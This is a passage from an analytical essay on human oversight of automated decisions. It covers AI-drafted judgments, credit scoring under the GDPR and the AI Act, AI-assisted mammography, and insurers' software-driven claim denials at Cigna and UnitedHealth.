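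An AI draft is worse than copied submissions in another respect, because neither side gets to answer it. The hospital's lawyers had seen the family's arguments and answered them, so the judge had a rebuttal in front of him when he chose what to copy. If an AI draft contains an argument that neither side made, or misstates a witness's evidence, the losing party finds out only when the judgment arrives. A judge who adopts such a draft has failed to hear the parties, even if she reads every word and sincerely agrees with it. She could cure much of this by inviting both sides to comment on any new point before she decides.

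### A risk score the judge said he did not need

In an older American case, State v. Loomis (2016), the judge was open about using software. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

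Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret. The judge then explained that he had used the score to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence, but must explain the other factors that support the sentence. It also required future reports to include warnings about the program's limits.

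The Wisconsin judge's situation was very different from the hypothetical judge's. COMPAS gave him only a rating, and he did the reasoning himself. He heard the arguments about the sentence and named facts about Loomis that Loomis could dispute.

His later statement is harder to assess. If the score made no difference, it is odd that he mentioned it when he ruled out probation. If it did make a difference, the statement was false, though he may well have believed it. A third possibility is that Loomis's history and the score were each enough on their own, like the appeal judge's two grounds. The judge could then truthfully say that removing the score would change nothing, even though it had influenced him. He was also defending his own sentence when he made the statement, and he had already seen the rating when he weighed everything else.

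If the Quebec arbitrator had sworn that he would have dismissed Osman's claim even without the invented cases, courts would differ on how much weight to give his statement. Sheehan might have given it some, since his test considers the effect of the breach on the award. In India the statement would be irrelevant, because fake precedents void a decision there whether or not they affected it.

### What Quebec's judges may use AI for

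The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) told judges that they may not delegate their decisions to an assistant or a computer program. In September 2026 Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, went further and jointly adopted rules on which tasks judges may give to AI. Months earlier, the newspaper La Presse had reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist.

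The Quebec courts' guidelines, quoted in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to help with some administrative work, and to find information in sources they specify. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the parts of a decision that cover these matters. They must not use AI if doing so would have the effect of "formulating the reasons for a decision". They must verify whatever it produces, and they can't blame the tool for an error.

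These rules are stricter than the practice in some other countries. Opperman's judgment mentions Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who had ChatGPT summarize an area of law while he was writing a judgment and called it "jolly useful". A Quebec judge probably could not do that, because the guidelines don't allow judges to use AI as a source of legal authority or reasoning.

Making the judge write first is sensible because writing can expose a bad conclusion and because her reasons then exist before the AI is involved. The permitted uses still carry some risk. A judge who asks an AI for the relevant passages in a long transcript will reason from the passages it selects. When the AI rephrases her draft, it can turn "the witness seemed unsure" into "the witness was unreliable", which is a different reason.

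The guidelines' larger weakness is enforcement. As Lee points out, they don't require judges to disclose that they used AI, so the losing side's lawyers have to check the citations and hope to find a mistake. Lee also thinks the temptation to use AI comes from overwork, which guidelines do nothing to reduce, and mentions the appeal of cutting four hours of drafting to forty minutes.

Quebec's judges don't yet have an approved AI tool, although the Superior Court tested some AI assistants with 22 volunteers between December 2025 and March 2026. The assistants could revise and translate text, find statutory provisions and correct citations, but the court did not authorize them to draft judgments or interpret the law. If the courts provide their own tool, it could record what each judge asked it to do. Because deliberations are secret, the parties probably couldn't see that record, but a court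 could use it to check whether its judges were following the rules.

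## Credit scores in Europe and the right to contest a decision

People who suspect that a judge or an official signed a decision without thinking usually have to prove it, and they can rarely see the records that would help. If the decision counts as automated, European data protection law lets them contest it and ask for a person to review it, without having to show what anyone was thinking. For years, though, an organisation could often avoid granting these rights by having somebody sign the decision. Two disputes over credit scores, one German and one Austrian, have made that harder.

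### How a signature could take the right away

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

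An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. Even then, the person must at least be able to put her side of the case, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It clearly applies if a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, but less clearly if a clerk has to approve the refusal. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that lawyers had long accepted that a token human was not enough to avoid the article. The clerk needed both the training and the authority to depart from what the software proposed. But on a widely held view, the article stopped applying once a person's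 involvement ensured a check of the individual case, even if that person then went along with the computer out of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily.

A trained clerk might open every file and have full authority to approve loans, yet never disagree with the software. On that view, her customers had no rights under Article 22, even though the software was in effect deciding. The rule also rewarded employers for adding a human check on paper, whether or not it changed a decision.

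### The score as the decision

The German dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had sent the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

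The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges there noticed that SCHUFA could decline to explain by saying it had made no decision, while the lender could not explain because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. They referred the issue to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

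The answer is in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. The court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. And the score affected people seriously because, as the Wiesbaden judges had found, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, then producing the score is itself an automated decision. The agency may produce it only under one of the exceptions, and the agency owes the explanation. (The CJEU left it to Wiesbaden to determine whether German law properly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which the judges there doubted.)

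The ruling doesn't depend on what anyone at the bank was thinking. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that a factual finding about how often low scores lead to refusals shows that the score is the decision. That frequency is much easier to investigate than whether a particular clerk thought about a particular file. A regulator could ask a bank for a year's refusals and compare them with the scores.

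But people can agree with a score without relying on it. At MIT Solve, people who had never seen the AI's recommendation still agreed with it more than half the time. A lender whose staff assessed every applicant thoroughly might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because those applicants were bad risks. The Wiesbaden judges had used the phrase "draws strongly" in their question, so the CJEU didn't have to explain how to tell reliance from coincidence, or how much reliance is enough. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would help, but few banks are likely to have done this.

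It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches beyond credit agencies. The CJEU emphasised that three parties were involved and that a narrow reading of "decision" would leave the applicant with nobody to ask. In the benefits office where Rosa and Simon work, the same agency runs the system and signs the letters, so it can't say that someone else has the information. The court's broad reading would still count against the agency if its lawyers argued that the system's recommendation is only a preparatory step.

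If the ruling applies there, it applies to Rosa's claimants as well as Simon's, because the office as a whole nearly always follows the recommendation and one conscientious officer doesn't change that. Rosa might find this insulting, but it means claimants don't have to work out which kind of officer they got.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Human involvement still matters after SCHUFA. A lender that treats a score as one consideration among several may not be drawing strongly on it, and someone who contests an automated decision needs a human who can change it.

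In guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly expects reviewers in its guidance on AI to weigh and interpret a recommendation and consider other factors, rather than apply it routinely.

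The UK then wrote the idea into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about it. It also drops the general ban, so organisations may now automate most serious decisions as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

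The British test depends on whether a human is involved at the point of decision, so a bank has a reason to put one there, as EU banks did before SCHUFA. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU. They could use the reference to profiling to reach a similar result. A judge could find that a clerk who approves a score within seconds has added nothing meaningful, but it would be harder to decide whether the same is true of a clerk who reads for ten minutes and always agrees.

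### What the applicant must be told

In the Austrian dispute, a mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not properly explained the assessment. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". She then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

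When the case reached another Viennese court, the judges noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her as a very good credit risk, although the assessment that lost her the contract had apparently shown the opposite. That information therefore probably did not explain the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data and let her understand which of her data the agency used. If the real assessment differed from the one she was shown, the agency must explain the difference. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation of her own score, and a plausible account of how such scores generally work is not enough.

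An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Viennese judges could instead accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

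That kind of explanation is useful because the agency can produce it by rerunning the calculation with one entry changed, so nobody has to trust a system's own description of its reasoning. It also gives the applicant something to act on. But it shows what made a difference to the result, which may not be a good reason for refusing anyone. If CK learned that she would have passed at an address two streets away, she would understand the decision and still have good reason to be angry about it.

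An agency can no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to withhold to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, is incompatible with the GDPR. The same procedure covers other people's data, so CK may never see the comparison scores that her expert asked for. She may have to rely on the authority to check whether the agency's explanation is true.

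According to the court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

### Two reviewers and a refused loan

Suppose Leyla applies to a bank for a 6,000-euro loan to buy a used van. A credit agency gives her a score of 61, and the bank's cut-off is 70. The bank refuses, and she contests the decision. She sends a letter from an energy company confirming that an unpaid bill in her name belonged to a former tenant, along with a contract for a new permanent job.

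Her objection goes to Martin, who sees the number 61 and the word "refuse" on his screen. He reads the letter and believes it, but he can't tell whether the agency counted the bill or how much difference it made. The job contract looks promising, but he doesn't know whether the score already takes her income into account. He upholds the refusal and writes that he has carefully considered her documents, which is true, but he couldn't weigh them against the reasons for the score because he didn't know what those were.

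Now suppose Leyla's objection goes to Ines, who can see what went into the score and recalculate it. The score would be 68 without the unpaid bill, 66 without Leyla's two recent changes of address, which also lost her points, and 73 without either. An explanation that varied one entry at a time would therefore have led Leyla to believe that neither the bill nor the moves affected the result, although together they account for the refusal.

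Ines removes the bill because it is an error. The changes of address are accurate, so she asks about them, and Leyla explains that her landlord sold one flat and the next was a three-month sublet. The score doesn't include the new job. After rent and other bills, Leyla has 420 euros left each month, and the loan would cost her 190. Ines approves the loan.

Ines could also have refused. If the new job had a probation period with five months to run, she might reasonably have wanted to wait. Leyla could respond by finding a guarantor or applying again in the spring. Whichever way she decided, Ines would have a reason from the case that she could state and defend, whereas Martin can only point to the score. He doesn't even have Tom's reason for deferring, because he knows nothing about how often the agency is right.

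A reviewer who has the relevant information still needs the authority to change the decision. If the bank's software won't release a loan to anyone who scores below 70, Ines has to refuse Leyla even if she can explain exactly why the refusal is wrong. Reviewers may also have formal authority but be discouraged from using it. A bank might require them to write a page of justification when they overrule the score, but nothing when they uphold it. If its reviewers had upheld 2,000 refusals in a row, it would be hard to believe that they were free to overrule the score.

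Ines's reasons are for the new decision. They don't show that anybody had a reason for the first one, and Article 22 doesn't require that anybody did. When an exception applies, EU law allows a decision that no person reasoned about, as long as a person will reconsider it on request. Pasquale would accept that arrangement only for simple, low-stakes matters. It doesn't help applicants who never object, because the score is the only decision made in their cases.

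EU consumer credit law now goes further than Article 22 in one respect. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which lenders have had to follow since 20 November 2026, lets a consumer ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, according to a European Parliament summary. The directive drops Article 22's word "solely", so a lender can't avoid this requirement by having an employee sign off on the decision. The assessment must also rest on relevant and accurate information about income and expenses. Martin would find it hard to comply with that if he can't see whether the score reflects any such information.

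### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a further right to an explanation that covers many decisions people make with an AI system's help. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the current text on its *Article 86* page. The right applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of what the decision was mainly based on. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

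Wendehorst and Dorffner say lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 wider than Article 22. Wendehorst has a stake in this, since her earlier proposals helped bring Article 86 about. The two think it covers any use of a system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the outcome. That would include Rosa's refusals, even though she read the file. But an introductory passage in the Act suggests a narrower scope, covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Under that wording, Rosa's office could argue that her own assessment came first.

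The requirement to describe the system's role could help people like Simon's claimant more than anything else in these laws. She didn't know that a system was involved, so she could hardly ask for its logs. But the office might reply with a standard sentence: "The system makes a recommendation, which an officer reviews before deciding." That would be accurate about the office's procedure but wrong about what Simon did. The article refers to the system's role in "the decision-making procedure", so the office could argue that it owes her nothing more. But the heading refers to "individual decision-making", which supports a claimant who wants to know what happened in her own case.

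BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues for a demanding interpretation of it in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says an explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the Act, including a lack of effective human oversight, and to complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants companies to give explanations without being asked and to give reasons when they refuse one. These proposals are recommendations for future guidelines and are not existing law.

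Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC notes that it doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 matters most when a human took a real part in the decision, because Article 22 may not apply then.

It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed many of the duties concerning high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which reproduces the amended dates, the first three sections of Chapter III now apply to credit and benefits systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is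 in Chapter IX, and the amendment neither reworded nor postponed it, so the right appears to have existed since August.

Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to a list that already exists, and that lawmakers could have explicitly postponed the right if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading fits the list of dates better, while the bank's fits the definition of "high-risk". Until a court decides, a cautious bank would answer requests, though banks that don't want to have an argument for refusing.

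The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used on them has also been postponed. Even if the applicant is right, nobody has to tell her that such a system was used, so she may not know to ask. Before the delay, Wendehorst and Dorffner described a similar problem for people who suspect that AI was involved but can't prove it. They suggest that where there are objective signs of AI use, such as when it is common in that industry, the organisation should have to give some account of how it decided.

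### When an EU body has to state its reasons

EU institutions and agencies have a separate and much older duty to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not a computer was involved. The EU's treaties require legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of good administration. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), an article on automation in public administration by the legal scholars Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck, examines this duty alongside the explanation rights in data protection law.

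A faithful explanation of an AI system's output may not give a reason that justifies the decision. Suppose an EU agency uses an AI system to assess research proposals, and an official rejects one that the system scored poorly. A faithful explanation of the score might be that the text resembled earlier proposals that had failed. This would tell the applicant how the system worked, but the official couldn't give it as a reason for rejection because resembling a failed proposal isn't one of the criteria in the call for applications. Another faithful explanation might be that the proposal allows only four months to recruit 600 patients. The official could include this in the rejection letter because feasibility is one of the criteria.

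Under the CJEU's settled case law, a statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person to understand it and for a court to review it. The second explanation, the sentence about the patients, meets both requirements. The court also treats whether an institution stated its reasons as a separate question from whether those reasons were right. An official who pasted in the sentence without opening the proposal could therefore appear, from the letter alone, to have satisfied the duty. She would be presenting the system's reasoning as the agency's, and a court would find out only from other evidence.

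She would still have another obligation to meet. In Technische Universität München (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty, which was allowed only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The European Commission consulted a group of experts, who advised that an equivalent existed, and it refused the exemption. It admitted that it always followed the group's advice because it had no other source of information. The CJEU held that the Commission had to examine all the relevant aspects of each case carefully and impartially, and let the university put its view. It annulled the refusal, partly because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope. The court didn't object to deference as such. An agency that always follows an AI system would presumably have to show that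 the system is competent to assess the kind of proposal being decided, and would still have to listen to the applicant.

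## Doctors who follow software, in the clinic and at the insurer

The European Commission lost the microscope case partly because nothing showed that its experts were competent. Hospitals can sometimes produce evidence that their medical software performs well. Health insurers' doctors also follow software when they deny coverage, often with much less evidence that it works. Treating doctors and insurers' doctors are both licensed and answer for what they sign, but they owe patients different explanations.

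### What a doctor has to tell a patient

In the clinic, a doctor's duty to give reasons is part of informed consent, the rule that a patient must know what she is agreeing to before treatment. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would.

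The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, gives more detail in *Decision making and consent* (2020). Doctors should usually explain the diagnosis, how uncertain it is, the options (including doing nothing), and the likely benefits and harms of each. The American Medical Association's code of ethics has a similar list.

These rules concern the patient's options more than how the doctor came to recommend one of them. A doctor who followed software could comply by accurately describing the risks and alternatives, without mentioning the software. Texas goes further and has required doctors since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. But a patient who learns that her doctor used AI still doesn't know whether the doctor examined the evidence or just accepted the result.

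### A woman recalled after a mammogram

Suppose Karin, who is 56 and feels well, has a routine mammogram. An AI system gives it a high risk score and marks a small area of the left breast. The radiologist, Dr Lind, calls her back for more tests, and Karin asks why.

Dr Lind may have looked at the marked area and seen a cluster of tiny, irregular calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of cancer. If so, the deposits are a reason from the case itself, even though the AI pointed them out. She can show Karin the image, and Karin might reply that she had a biopsy in that spot six years ago.

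Or Dr Lind may have seen nothing unusual and recalled Karin because of the score. Her only reason is then the AI's reliability, but the evidence for that is good. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The AI assigned one radiologist to most mammograms and two to the riskiest, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

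Those figures are a good reason to use the AI, but Karin can't tell from them how worried to be. They measure how often the radiologists found cancer in women who had it, and she wants to know how many recalled women have cancer. In an earlier report on the trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) put this at about 30 percent with AI and 26 percent without. Those are averages over all recalls, including those where the radiologist could see a tumour. When the radiologist can see nothing, the chance may be much lower.

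The trial also tested radiologists who used the AI but decided for themselves whom to recall. Its results might no longer apply if radiologists started recalling everyone with a high score.

Dr Lind could honestly tell Karin that the software rated her mammogram as high risk, that she herself can't see why, that most recalled women don't have cancer, and that an ultrasound will tell them more. Karin would then know enough to accept or refuse. It would be worse if Dr Lind felt she needed a visible finding, stared at the marked area until it looked dense, and reported "suspicious density". She might believe her own report, as many participants in the choice blindness experiments seem to have believed their explanations.

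The score only has to justify a recall, which means an anxious week for Karin and perhaps a needle biopsy. A pathologist will have examined her cells before anyone recommends surgery, and by then her doctors will have a reason based on her own case.

### The comparison with unexplained drugs

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood in bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London cites this history to argue that an AI system's accuracy should matter more in medicine than whether anyone can explain it.

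The comparison holds well for consent. A patient offered lithium needs to know how likely it is to help, what it may do to her kidneys and thyroid, and what else she could take. Trials can answer such questions about lithium or AI without explaining how either works.

It works less well as an account of the doctor's reasons. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can't explain how the drug will work, but he can say that this patient should have it because she has had two manic episodes and other drugs have failed. If Dr Lind recalls Karin on the score alone, she can't explain why she chose Karin. The score is more like a blood test that predicts disease for unknown reasons. Doctors use such tests, but they usually know what can distort them. A prostate infection, for example, can raise the level of the protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. Dr Lind may not know what can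 distort the AI's score.

A drug also stays the same from year to year, while a hospital may update its software or buy a new scanner. The Swedish results are evidence about one system, used on particular machines by radiologists who knew how to use it. A hospital elsewhere would need to check whether its own results were similar.

### Explanations computed after the result

Some AI systems come with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result most. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation because a separate method estimates it after the system has produced its output. Critics have called such explanations "fool's gold" because they only approximate what the system did. The critics also cite a test in which some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

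*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that the explanations are approximations but argues that they are still useful. It cites a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The heat maps made experts more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues' medical students, by contrast, followed explained advice more often whether it was right or wrong. The results may differ because radiologists can look at the coloured area and judge it for themselves.

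Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgment, and hospitals rely on them anyway. That is true, but the choice blindness experiments suggest the mismatch may be a reason to trust experts' explanations less. Dr Lind can also question a colleague about a doubtful finding, which she can't do with a heat map.

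Their most contentious claim is that post-hoc explanations can help doctors justify decisions they make with AI, especially alongside information about how developers built and tested the system. The objection is that knowing what influenced a system doesn't show that its output is correct, so a doctor who points to a heat map of those influences may sound more justified without being so.

Hatherley and colleagues nearly concede this in a footnote. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because he fears for his own role, but says he is rejecting it because there is no money. If there really is no money, they say, he has given a good justification that wasn't his reason. But they add that such a justification is a poor guide to what he will do, because he would still refuse if money became available.

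The same test works for Dr Lind. Suppose she shows Karin the coloured area, and Karin explains that she has a scar there. If this makes Dr Lind reconsider, the area was part of her reason. If she still wants the ultrasound because the score was high, the heat map only made the recall look better founded, and Karin was responding to something that wasn't the reason for it. The defence of post-hoc explanations is therefore convincing when they help doctors check the AI, but much weaker when doctors use them to explain a decision that rested on the score.

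### Cigna's batches of refusals

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. This doctor never examines the patient. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, carried out these reviews.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. One of Cigna's doctors signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". Company records showed that she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

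She was using a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed which tests and treatments it accepted for which illnesses. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about a hundred hours in total.

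Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because reviews took place after treatment. But in an internal presentation from 2014, the company had estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million.

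If the former employees are right, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter could still have truthfully explained that Cigna's list didn't include this test for the diagnosis on his claim. He could then have asked whether his own doctor had entered the wrong code, or argued that the list was wrong. But the words "medically necessary" implied that a doctor had made a clinical judgment about him. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, also has software that blocks wrongly coded claims, but it doesn't use that software to refuse payment on medical grounds.

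When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor did give a reason based on the case, which was that his records showed no previously documented deficiency. That was a poor reason to reject the test, because the test was how a deficiency would be documented. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal PXDX refusals. For nearly everyone else, the first doctor's signature would be final, and the company would learn little about how often its list was wrong. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee later noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare plans won about 80 percent of their appeals over advance approval for treatment. Those appeals concerned a different kind of decision, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

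Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna's lawyers called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a later filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court dismissed some of the claims. Only two of the six plaintiffs from 2025 appear in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked in August for more time. Both sides were still preparing their arguments about whether those two plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

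### Who decided at UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. After the insurer stopped paying, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients sued over a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how long the patient will need care (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

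The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using these estimates in place of doctors' judgment. They also allege that about 90 percent of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, which is the source of the "90 percent error rate" often quoted online. But Potter points out that this figure covers only appealed refusals, which the complaint puts at about 0.2 percent of all refusals. The figure doesn't show how often the rest were wrong.

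In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The other two survived because they rest on contracts in which UnitedHealth promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court may therefore have to determine whether people or software made the decisions, much as the Quebec court did with the arbitrator, although here the question arises from the insurer's promise to its customers.

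In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's lawyers deny that software replaced anyone. They say about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use nH Predict to plan for patients' discharge and to help schedule reviews. Coordinators may approve further care, but only the company's roughly 122 doctors can refuse it. The lawyers say these doctors review each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict.

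If this is accurate, the doctors could have had genuine reasons for every refusal. The software could still have affected the outcome by influencing when a coordinator reviewed a patient and sent the case to a doctor. Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. A coordinator under that pressure might refer a patient as soon as the predicted days ran out, so the prediction could affect the outcome even if the doctor didn't know it.

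The patients' lawyers can now investigate this. In March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. Elkins cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs the program. UnitedHealth started using both in 2019, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

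The patients received little explanation at the time. Federal rules require a notice when coverage of a nursing-facility stay is about to end, but a patient gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. Most patients therefore never see the detailed explanation, and whoever writes it already knows which conclusion it has to support.

No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs are right. In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the main allegations. At that point, the court had not allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected patients. Under a timetable from May, the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027, but in September the judge extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others.

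### What the law requires of the doctor who signs

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may decide what is medically necessary, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software used in the process may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

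So a signature is not enough. A doctor who refused fifty claims in ten seconds could not have considered fifty medical histories. Another part of California's insurance rules requires refusal letters to explain the decision clearly, including the criteria used and the clinical reasons.

However, the law doesn't set a minimum review time or specify whether the doctor may see the software's recommendation first. It would also be hard to enforce against someone like Simon, because regulators can inspect the software but would probably need logs to find out how little the doctor had read.

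Arizona comes closer to prohibiting deference. Since July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The word "solely" could cause the same trouble it did in European data protection law.

Older laws may already forbid rubber-stamping. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in judging each case, and its regulators told ProPublica that a doctor who merely approved the software's matches would find it hard to comply.

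State laws like these wouldn't have protected Lokken, because he had a private Medicare plan and federal law overrides most state rules for such plans. In 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing almost exactly that, and UnitedHealth denies it.

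### Why Karin's doctor may defer and Cigna's may not

The Swedish trial gives Dr Lind much better evidence than Cigna or UnitedHealth has made public, but better evidence alone wouldn't make the insurers' practice acceptable. Suppose Cigna had shown that its list was right 95 percent of the time. Van Terheyden could still object that state law required a doctor to review his claim so that somebody would notice if the list was wrong about it. Cigna's doctor couldn't detect that error from the list's average accuracy.

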